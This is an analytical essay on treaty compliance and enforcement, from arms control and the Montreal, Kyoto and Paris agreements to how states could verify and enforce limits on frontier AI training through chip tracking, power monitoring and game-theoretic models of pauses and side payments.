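A serious objection to all this evidence is that states may keep their treaties because they choose ones that require little of them. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, made this argument in reply to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply and concluded that punishment was seldom necessary. If a country plans to build 100 missiles and signs a limit of 100, it will comply perfectly, but the treaty will have changed nothing. A limit of 50 would achieve more but also give the country more reason to cheat, so it would need stronger enforcement.

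Several of the successes fit this objection. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed the ban. Scharre and Lamberth count the bans on weapons in Antarctica, on the moon and on the seabed as successes, but weapons there had little military value. The biological ban also shows that a signatory that wants the weapon can break a treaty that has neither inspectors nor reliable penalties.

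The objection is weaker for treaties that made states give up weapons they already had. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, many only a few years old. The naval powers scrapped battleships after 1922 and spent less on large warships for over a decade, while their spending on other weapons continued. They may have been glad to save the money, but each wanted to save it only if the others did too, and the treaty gave them reason to expect that the others would.

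The best reply to Downs and his colleagues comes from the stag hunt, where a state is happy to comply with a treaty provided its rival does the same. Without the treaty, it might have built the weapons out of fear, so its willingness to comply doesn't show that it would have held back anyway. But their point about enforcement still holds in a prisoner's dilemma. None of the nine attempts produced a penalty that could reliably stop a great power. The Baruch Plan would have tried to create one, which is part of why the Soviet Union rejected it.

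Selection effects can also make inspection look less effective than it is. States insist on inspectors when they distrust each other most and have the most to lose, but they did not require them when they banned expanding bullets in 1899. Treaties with inspectors could therefore fail as often as treaties without them, even if inspection helps a great deal.

The end of New START in February 2026 may provide some evidence about which side is right. The Federation of American Scientists notes that both countries planned their new nuclear forces on the assumption that the limits would continue. It estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its missiles and bombers to capacity. Bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks, while submarines would need many months. A rapid increase after the treaty's end would suggest that it had been holding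 the two countries back. If the numbers stay where they were, the limits may have required little restraint, but the two countries could also be deterring each other without a treaty. Six days after the limits expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to them only as long as the United States did.

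## Whether limits on AI development could be checked

Most proposals for checking a limit on AI start with computing power, because chips, data centres and power lines are physical objects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes rules based on a compute threshold, the amount of computing power a developer would need to break the agreement. Inspectors would have to check how developers use any computing power above that threshold.

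Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a typical chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A developer that wanted to finish a forbidden run in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. Including cooling, the chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

### What inspectors could observe

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several compare controlling advanced chips to controlling the material for nuclear bombs. Chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain.

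Inspectors could begin with chip factories' production records, follow each shipment to its buyer, and count the chips in the buyer's data centres. If a factory made 500,000 chips and inspectors found 470,000, the missing 30,000 would be enough for a forbidden training run. The count would never be perfect, because chips break and a buyer could falsely report working chips as scrapped.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A 40-megawatt site needs cooling equipment and heavy power connections that satellites can photograph, and its electricity supplier knows how much power it uses. But satellite images and power records don't show what the chips are computing.

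Developers could declare their large training runs in advance, giving the number of chips, the dates and the purpose. Inspectors could compare each declaration with the site's power use and the developer's logs. To hide a false declaration, a developer would have to make the power records and logs match it.

### What would be hard to observe

A secret cluster of 3,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to finish a forbidden training run. But if researchers found a method that needed only a tenth as much computing, the same cluster could finish in under 100 days. The parties could lower the computing threshold in response, but inspectors would then have to watch many more ordinary data centres. A developer could also spread its chips over several sites. *How to Catch a GPU* covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether someone could break an agreement using consumer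 graphics chips.

Better algorithms are harder to detect than chips because a researcher can memorize one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a draft agreement that would restrict some research as well as chips, since AI would otherwise keep improving through better data and algorithms. Inspectors would still know whom to interview and which computers to examine, because few people can currently advance frontier AI and they need compute to test their ideas. Inspection will get harder if AI systems take over much of the research.

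A trained model's weights are a file, so they are easy to move. A thief who copies them needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it. Hatz notes that this problem could undermine controls on hardware and has no direct equivalent in nuclear technology.

Even at a known data centre, inspectors may struggle to tell whether a chip is running a model for customers or training a new one. When a model answers a customer, data passes through its layers from first to last, while in training, corrections also pass back from last to first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a setup in which an operator would keep the early layers on one group of chips and the later layers on another, and the network between them would let data flow only forwards, so that corrections could not pass back. This would probably require custom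 equipment, and it is unclear how easily an operator could get around it.

Inspectors could also look for unusually large jobs, since a big training run uses thousands of chips for many days. This works badly against a government, which can split a large job into several that look harmless.

### Methods that exist and methods still on paper

Inspectors could visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit is not yet feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

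Some remote checks are also fairly well established. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) counts video inspections of data centres among these, as well as checks of whether a buyer's declared use of its chips fits its line of business. Audits of how much computing cloud companies provide to each customer are newer. Governments could use these methods to enforce export controls today, and learn which ones work before they have to rely on them in an AI treaty.

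Researchers are still testing whether electricity use can reveal AI training. Chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines how well a meter outside the chips could detect this rhythm, including when the operator tries to hide it, but uses simulated data because real measurements from data centres weren't available. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that a real chip, an NVIDIA H200, draws while training, serving customers and doing other work. Some of the training it measures is hidden inside work declared as serving. Inspectors at a real site would have to monitor thousands of chips, and the owner might tamper with the meters.

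*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, still at the proposal stage, which would record a fingerprint (a short code computed from the data) for everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The two sides wouldn't have to find a processor they both trusted. The fingerprints would only be raw evidence of what the chips had done, and inspectors would need other methods to decide whether that activity broke the agreement.

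All these methods check what developers do with chips. A rule about what a model can do or how safely it behaves would be much harder to check. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, such as a missile's neutron emissions. Researchers have no comparable way to look inside a model and show that it won't cause harm. A limit on the size of training runs is therefore easier to verify than a promise to build only safe models, although the promise is closer to what people want.

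### Whether AI falls in the "dead zone"

A government may refuse inspections even if the technology for them works. States have reached almost no agreements on technologies, such as drones, that are both widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian versions. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and space technology entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft able to dock with a satellite could repair or sabotage it. American officials feared that inspections would expose the country's most sensitive military and commercial information.

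Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may look like a civilian one from the outside, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. A government could also convert a civilian model to military use without building a new factory. Because AI is becoming part of many weapons and products, an inspector who studied one system could learn about many others. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

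This is a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies rated. Those were weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and technologies that only make other weapons better were left out. The forecast also assumes that an agreement would have to separate military AI from civilian AI. A pause on large training runs would apply to both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. They would still have to tell training a model from serving it to users, but the two differ in how chips exchange data and perhaps in how chips use power.

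Frontier training is also less widespread than AI in general. A few companies train frontier models at a few sites, and millions of businesses can then use them. Nuclear technology is similarly concentrated, and governments let inspectors examine it closely partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. If the same data centre trains models, serves banks and analyses intelligence for the army, the comparison is weaker and the trade-off between transparency and security would be severe.

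Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this helped make the 1972 missile limits possible, separately from any improvement in satellites. AI developers could create a similar distinction by training models only at designated sites and building their other data centres so that training there is difficult. Hatz cites a similar proposal, drawn from the INF Treaty, to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish.

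The dead zone therefore convincingly describes military AI as a whole, but it describes frontier training less convincingly as long as that training needs enormous clusters. If small clusters become enough, the description will fit frontier training too.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how they use technologies such as AI rather than who has them. For example, governments could agree not to let AI launch cyberattacks on hospitals, and watch for such attacks. They acknowledge that nobody can respond to a violation until after the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not for a model that escapes human control.

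### Comparisons with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Dasdan is more pessimistic still. His paper compares AI with older weapons on eight points, and AI comes out worst on all of them.

| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating military from civilian use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
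| Verification | Observable facilities | Observable materials | Unobservable software |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time available to negotiate | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military only | Military only | Military and economic |

The score of eight out of eight exaggerates the difference. The rows on strategic value, separation and motives all rest largely on AI being useful to both armies and businesses, so Dasdan partly counts the same problem three times. The verification row understates how hard it is to check limits on biological weapons, given how long the Soviet Union hid a huge programme. It also overstates the difficulty for AI, because training the software requires chips. Dasdan himself estimates that a frontier model costs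 hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which is a high barrier for most organisations.

Other obstacles are harder to dismiss. Countries took decades to negotiate the main agreements on chemical and nuclear weapons, and an agreement on AI may be needed sooner. Leading in AI also brings prestige, so a country that holds back gets little credit for it. Dasdan adds that testing for dangerous capabilities requires building the system that an agreement is supposed to prevent.

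Hatz found that verification was a dominant theme in proposals for international AI agreements, and many of the researchers she reviewed doubted that it could match nuclear inspection. One of them, Mauricio Baker, thought governments could reduce the difficulty to a level that nuclear inspectors have already handled if they focused on chips and developed the methods and institutions early. But chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive, and they are harder to detect. There has also been no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to convince all governments of the danger.

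Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because we learn something from finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI. Dasdan's table shows which parts of an agreement need a new approach, but it doesn't rule out finding one that works.

### A pause that gets harder to police

Even if inspectors could police a pause at first, they might not be able to later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months.

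If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. At first it gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but it gets less from them as the gap closes. If it waits two years before cheating, it starts from the same model with 16 times as much compute and catches up in 5.7 months. The leader appears just as far ahead, but has less than half as long to discover the breakout and respond.

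Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the honest country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. If the chance of that is *c*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*c* on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from pausing when *c* is at least 32 percent.

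Inspectors have to discover cheating faster to keep *c* at 32 percent when there is less time to respond. If they discover it at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of discovering it within *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a joint pause and a race, so *m* can't exceed about 0.056. *m* can meet both limits only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

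| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Payoff from pausing, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1 to each country, both would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need at month 24. The agreement already stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. Gan also calculates how that date changes under other assumptions, applied one at a time.

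| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

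Verified safety research helps by making the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. In the example, it cuts the chance of a catastrophe while both countries comply from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, because a country that started cheating later than that wouldn't catch up before the 36-month pause ended.

These dates come from one author's model with illustrative inputs, and Gan doesn't offer them as predictions about a real treaty. The dates depend most on compute growth and the cost of monitoring. The monitoring cost is probably the most important assumption, because doubling it rules out an agreement from the start and Gan chose the number without evidence for it. The figure also leaves out the risk that inspectors would learn military secrets.

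The model's standard for deterrence is also low, because a 32 percent chance of discovery leaves a cheat with a 68 percent chance of success. A government that wanted to reduce the cheat's chance to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring at the start. That would cost 5.2, and neither country would accept a cost above 1.5.

But the model may be too pessimistic in treating being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader did nothing until the pause ended, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that milestone mattered, cheating would give the follower no decisive advantage.

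The follower's catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so the parties could also keep it from shrinking by freezing the number of chips. Gan doesn't model such a freeze. Chips are among the easiest things for inspectors to count, but both countries would give up whatever their businesses could have done with more chips.

### Agreeing to inspections and acting on what they find

Engineers can make monitoring cheaper, which in Gan's example could allow an agreement that lasts nearly three years where there would otherwise be none. They can also make monitoring less intrusive, for example by replacing a resident inspector with a power meter. But *How to Catch a GPU*, which analyses only the technical methods, notes that an agreement also needs rules and an institution to enforce them. Governments would have to let inspectors into data centres that may also serve their armed forces,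 and decide how much evidence proves a violation.

An AI agreement would also need a way to respond to violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites and report what it finds, but cannot punish anyone. It refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, so it could do little if either broke an AI agreement.

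In Gan's model, the honest country responds to cheating by restarting its own programme, but it may not want to. Gan also considers much higher risks, where a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

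## What the ozone and climate agreements show about joining and staying

A threat to abandon an agreement deters cheating only if the other members would carry it out. The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used this condition to explain why some treaties keep nearly every country as a member while others can't keep even a handful. Downs and his colleagues had argued that states comply with treaties mainly because the treaties demand little. Barrett found that even if every country kept every promise it signed, demanding treaties would still attract few members, because a country that doesn't want to bear the cost can refuse to sign.

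### Why a treaty can get stuck at four members

Suppose 100 countries share a problem such as air pollution. A country that acts to reduce it pays 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country that acts alone therefore loses 7. If all 100 act, each pays 10 and receives 300, for a net gain of 290.

Suppose some countries form a treaty, and its members act only when they gain from it as a group. Three members would each pay 10 to receive 9, so they do nothing. Four members each pay 10 to receive 12, so they act and gain 2 each. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop and the leaver would lose its gain of 2. A fifth country would gain 5 by joining, since it would receive 15 and pay 10, but it gains 12 by staying out. The only stable treaty therefore has four members, who gain 2 each, while the 96 outsiders gain 12 each.

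If all 100 countries signed a treaty under which everyone stops if anyone leaves, the threat would not be believable. After one country left, the other 99 would still gain 287 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so the leaver can predict that they won't stop just to punish it for saving 7. In the treaty of four, the same threat is believable because the three who remain would lose 1 each by carrying on.

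In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players, so Axelrod's results seem to allow more cooperation than this. Barrett adds that the players must also be unable to do better by agreeing to overlook the offence. This condition is harder to meet with more countries, because they hurt themselves more by punishing one of them.

The stable number of members depends on how much good each country's action does. In this table the cost is still 10.

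| Benefit to every country when one acts | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all 100 act | Total gain from the stable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 59,000 | 1,180 |
| 3 | 4 | 29,000 | 1,160 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 2,000 | 680 |
| 0.101 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the bottom row, every country joins, but a global treaty brings little gain. Barrett found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can sustain full cooperation among about 200 countries only when the total gains are small. Harstad (2024) notes in *On International Cooperation* that at most three countries take part in another common version of the model, which has differently shaped costs and benefits.

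These models treat all countries as identical, though Barrett admits they "most certainly are not". They also leave out ways negotiators can change how much a country loses by staying outside an agreement.

### Expectations in place of enforcement

In the example with a benefit of 3, the members could penalise outsiders, perhaps by limiting trade with them, so that each outsider loses 0.2 for every country in the treaty. Without the penalty, a country is better off by 7 if it stays out, so joining becomes the better choice once the penalty is more than 7, which happens when more than 35 countries have joined. With 20 members, the penalty is only 4 and outsiders stay out, but with 99 members it is 19.8 and the last country joins.

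The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with 100 players, in which either nobody joins or everybody does. Negotiators can make full participation more likely by adding a minimum participation rule, under which the treaty takes effect only after, say, 36 countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early then risks nothing if too few follow, and once 36 have ratified, all the others want to join.

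Barrett's 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* centres on this. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, summarises its argument that states struggle to enforce agreements to cooperate but can coordinate relatively easily. A well-designed treaty therefore turns an enforcement problem, where each country wants to cheat, into one of expectations, where each wants to join if enough others will.

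Smallpox eradication is another of his examples. A country that wipes out the disease at home still has to vaccinate people as long as travellers can bring it back. If every other country has wiped it out, the last one wants to do the same, because that would end the disease everywhere and let it stop paying for vaccine.

The example with the penalty generously assumes that members would impose it and that doing so would cost them nothing. Trade restrictions usually hurt both sides, so a government may threaten them and then not impose them.

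### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989, after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it. The first version required members to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990, members agreed to eliminate most CFCs by the end of the century. Nearly every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

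Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives much of the credit to a ban on members trading CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. As membership grew, a country that stayed out could sell its refrigerators to fewer customers, like the outsiders in the example. Members also had their own reason to carry out the threat, because without the ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there, undoing some of the members' work. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the ban.

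*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites research by Ulrich Wagner which found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify. This is better evidence for a tipping point than high membership alone, which could also result from countries joining for separate reasons.

Under the treaty, rich countries also paid poorer ones to take part. Since 1990, they have contributed to a Multilateral Fund that covers the extra cost of giving up the chemicals, and by July 2007 they had put in $2.27 billion. Poorer countries got easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point.

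Threats and payments mattered again when members broke the rules. Russia openly violated the treaty in the 1990s. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, found that Russia changed its behaviour only in response to large payments and threats of trade sanctions, both from outside the treaty's own compliance procedure. That procedure was weak because negotiators designed it after settling most of the limits, when countries that feared strong enforcement could reject anything but a mild version. Victor recommends negotiating enforcement and limits together.

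### How much the substitutes did

Another explanation of Montreal's success is that giving up CFCs was cheap and countries would have done it anyway. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s, a decade before the treaty. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that joining would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. If it cut its use alone, it would still gain $1,373 billion at the same cost. On those figures it had no reason to free ride, and the FAO chapter concludes that the treaty may not have achieved much more than countries would have done separately.

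Producers also came to support the ozone treaty. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it would support international limits. These companies were also best placed to develop and sell the replacements. Barrett points out that the treaty created a market for the replacements while closing the market for CFCs. Fossil-fuel producers have had no comparable replacement to sell, and several countries that depend on those producers have opposed limits.

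Technology explains much of the success, but more than $2,200 billion of the estimated American benefit, over 60 percent, depended on other countries taking part, which the treaty was meant to secure. The estimate covers one rich country with a pale-skinned majority and an early start on substitutes, so it can't show that India or China would have given up cheap refrigeration without the fund and the trade ban. Chemical companies also had more reason to invest in substitutes once governments had promised to outlaw the original chemicals.

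Barrett describes the starting conditions as "unusually favourable" and says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. It is reasonable to credit the substitutes with making a global ban affordable, and the treaty with bringing in countries that would otherwise have waited and with making the substitutes worth developing sooner.

### Kyoto's targets and Canada's exit

At Kyoto in December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. Developing countries took on no limits. Kyoto also had a minimum participation rule, which required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. But countries outside the treaty faced no penalty and got whatever benefit it produced without having to limit their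 own emissions, so a growing membership gave them no added reason to join.

The United States agreed in the Kyoto Protocol to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels, although the Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify the treaty, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Part of the American objection was the fear of leakage, in which factories move to countries without emissions limits.

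The American refusal meant that the treaty could no longer take effect without most of the remaining countries, which gave them more bargaining power. This participation requirement was supposed to bring countries in, but it also helped them get easier terms. Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon that their forests absorbed. Russia's limit was equal to its 1990 emissions, although the collapse of Soviet industry had put it far below that level, and in 2005 its emissions were still 29 percent below the limit. It could sell the difference to other countries without cutting emissions.

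Members that missed their targets had little to fear either. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country also had to agree to its own limit for that period. A country that would otherwise have accepted 500 tonnes could hold out for 630, and the penalty would then bring its limit back to 500. It could also miss the second target and postpone the cuts again.

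The other members could suspend an offender's right to trade emission permits, but that would have hurt some of them. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price for countries that needed to buy permits, and suspending a large buyer would have lowered it for countries that wanted to sell.

Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 percent below 1990 levels, but by 2005 they were 25 percent above 1990 levels. A new government gave up on the target, announced in December 2011 that Canada would leave, and completed the withdrawal a year later, before the final accounts for the period. Canada's case showed that Kyoto had no serious punishment for missing a target and that a country could leave when even a mild penalty was due.

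Barrett compares this with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. WTO rules then allowed the European Union to retaliate, and it drew up tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President Bush needed in the next election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. The European Union could aim its punishment at the United States and had an interest in carrying it out, whereas nobody can withhold a stable climate from Canada alone.

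Kyoto's supporters had seen it as a first step toward tighter limits, so part of its failure was that those limits never followed. Its cuts were also too small to provide much evidence about larger ones. The Montreal Protocol did more to reduce greenhouse emissions than Kyoto, although that was not its purpose. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and a 2007 study that Barrett cites estimated that eliminating them had already reduced greenhouse emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

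### Paris and the latest projections

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national limits with pledges that each country writes for itself. Countries report on their progress and submit new pledges every five years. Their shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. No country faces a penalty for missing its pledge or for leaving. Nearly every country joined, as Barrett's model would predict for a treaty that places so little burden on its members. Harstad describes the choice as between deep but narrow agreements and broad but shallow ones.

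Barrett and Dannenberg tested this method in a laboratory. Players agreed on a collective goal, pledged contributions to a pot, and then chose how much to give (Inside Climate News, *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*). They all got a large payout if the pot was big enough to prevent a catastrophe, but they knew only a range for the amount needed. In some groups, players also reviewed each other's contributions. *The Paris Agreement* (Barrett 2016) reports that review led groups to set higher goals and pledge more, but players didn't contribute any more.

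Uncertainty about the threshold helps to explain this. Suppose ten players would each lose 50 in a catastrophe, and a chip is worth 1 to whoever keeps it. If everybody knows that preventing the catastrophe takes 150 chips, and the players are on course to contribute exactly 150, a player who withholds one chip loses 50. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, contributing that chip reduces the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the player, who therefore keeps the chip.

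The record since 2015 is mixed. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's October estimates of warming by 2100:

| If countries ... | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| continue their current policies | 2.8°C |
| carry out their pledges in full, with similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| also meet their net-zero targets | about 2.1°C |

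A year earlier, the estimate for full pledges was 2.3–2.5°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). It rose partly because the agency revised past emissions upwards and partly because it stopped counting the American pledge. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement for a second time, effective January 2026. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* reports that American emissions also grew more in 2025 than any other country's.

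The United States sent no delegates to the November 2026 climate conference in Turkey, its second absence in a row. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement after fossil fuel debate* reports that the talks collapsed after European and vulnerable countries refused a text that didn't mention fossil fuels. The draft noted that warming projections before the Paris agreement were above 4°C, which suggests that the outlook has improved. But solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same decade, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the improvement would have happened without Paris.

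The Paris Agreement has at least survived the departure of the world's second-largest emitter. Other governments didn't quickly follow, perhaps because they would gain little by leaving. The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, while the UN agency's path for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45 percent cut.

### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade restrictions to enforce climate policy, as the Montreal Protocol had done for ozone. Countries in his "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In his calculations, some combinations of carbon price and tariff lead every country to join, so no one pays the tariff. Others produce a partial club or none.

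Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumes outsiders have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Suppose the outsiders in the earlier example do retaliate, so that each member loses 0.2 for every country outside. A country then gains from joining only after more than 67 countries have joined, compared with 35 without retaliation. Retaliation would therefore cause a club of 40 to fall apart, when it would otherwise grow to include every country.

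In one experiment, groups could link trade to a shared good. In some groups, a single vote was enough to start the link. In others, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Players tried linking more often under the first rule, but they succeeded more often and earned more overall under the second. A minimum participation rule thus leads to fewer attempts, but it prevents a small group from starting a trade war it can't win.

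Real governments have shown some of the same resistance. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods. This charge is milder than a club tariff because it is meant to stop foreign producers from undercutting European ones that pay for their emissions. Many developing countries still criticised such unilateral trade measures at the 2026 conference, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), published by an advocacy group that sympathises with those countries.

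Conditional offers have had little effect when nothing rewarded joining or penalized staying out. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax if other rich countries adopted one, and before Kyoto it offered a 15 percent cut in emissions on similar terms. The others declined both times. The offers gave a country that preferred to free ride no new reason to act, and the AI laboratories' promises to pause if their rivals do have the same weakness.

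### A treaty with two members

Barrett's model is more encouraging about AI than about the climate, because far fewer parties need to join. Suppose there are two leading countries, and each one that holds back loses 5 but makes both safer, which is worth 3 to each. A country that holds back alone loses 2 overall. If both hold back, each gains 6 and loses 5, for a net gain of 1. Each would still prefer to race while the other holds back, because it would gain 3 and lose nothing. But if either left the treaty, the other would lose 2 by continuing to hold back, so it would race too, and both would end up with 0. Because each country can expect this response, a treaty between the two enforces itself.

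A third power might not join, because with the same numbers it gets 6 by staying outside and 4 by joining. Two countries would then restrain development while the third free rides. If the benefit were 2, all three would be needed, because two members alone would each give up 5 to get 4. Having few parties therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will join. The model also assumes that each country's restraint adds to safety whatever the others do. If one careless developer can cause a global catastrophe, two powers may gain very little from a treaty that leaves out the third.

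In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, signed a treaty of this sort to protect fur seals. Canadian and Japanese ships were killing so many seals at sea that the herds, which bred on Russian and American islands, were close to extinction. The treaty banned hunting at sea and let officials of each country board the others' ships, and the Americans and Russians shared their harvest with Canada and Japan. According to the FAO chapter, if members couldn't agree on a remedy for a violation, any of them could give notice and end the whole treaty nine months later. That threat was strong because all four would have lost the herds.

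The shared pelts were a side payment, and an AI treaty might need one too. Suppose the leading country loses 5 by holding back and its rival loses 9, because a freeze would keep the rival behind. Each country's restraint also benefits both countries by 4 each. If both hold back, the leader has a net gain of 3 and the rival a net loss of 1, so the rival refuses. If the leader pays the rival 2, both gain 1. The payment could be money, or access to the leader's models for medicine and science. American officials did hand over sealskins, but a government might find it hard to explain to voters why it was paying its main competitor.

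### Chips as the lever

Access to advanced chips might give countries a reason to join an AI agreement, as access to trade did for the Montreal Protocol on ozone. A few companies dominate the chip supply, including the designer Nvidia in the United States, the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. The governments of these places could allow sales only to countries that accept limits on training. A country outside the agreement would lose more as more suppliers joined. The ban would benefit members even if it persuaded nobody to join, because outsiders would have fewer chips to use in the AI race. Members of the Montreal Protocol had the same kind of interest in their trade ban.

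Threatening to withhold chips from countries that refuse a treaty would probably work best on those that buy chips and have no chip industry of their own. The threat is weaker against China because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips there, so China has less to lose by refusing. American negotiators could offer to lift the restrictions if China accepts limits, but those chips would also make a Chinese breakout faster if the deal failed. China could retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need, and every year of restrictions gives it more reason to build its own chips.

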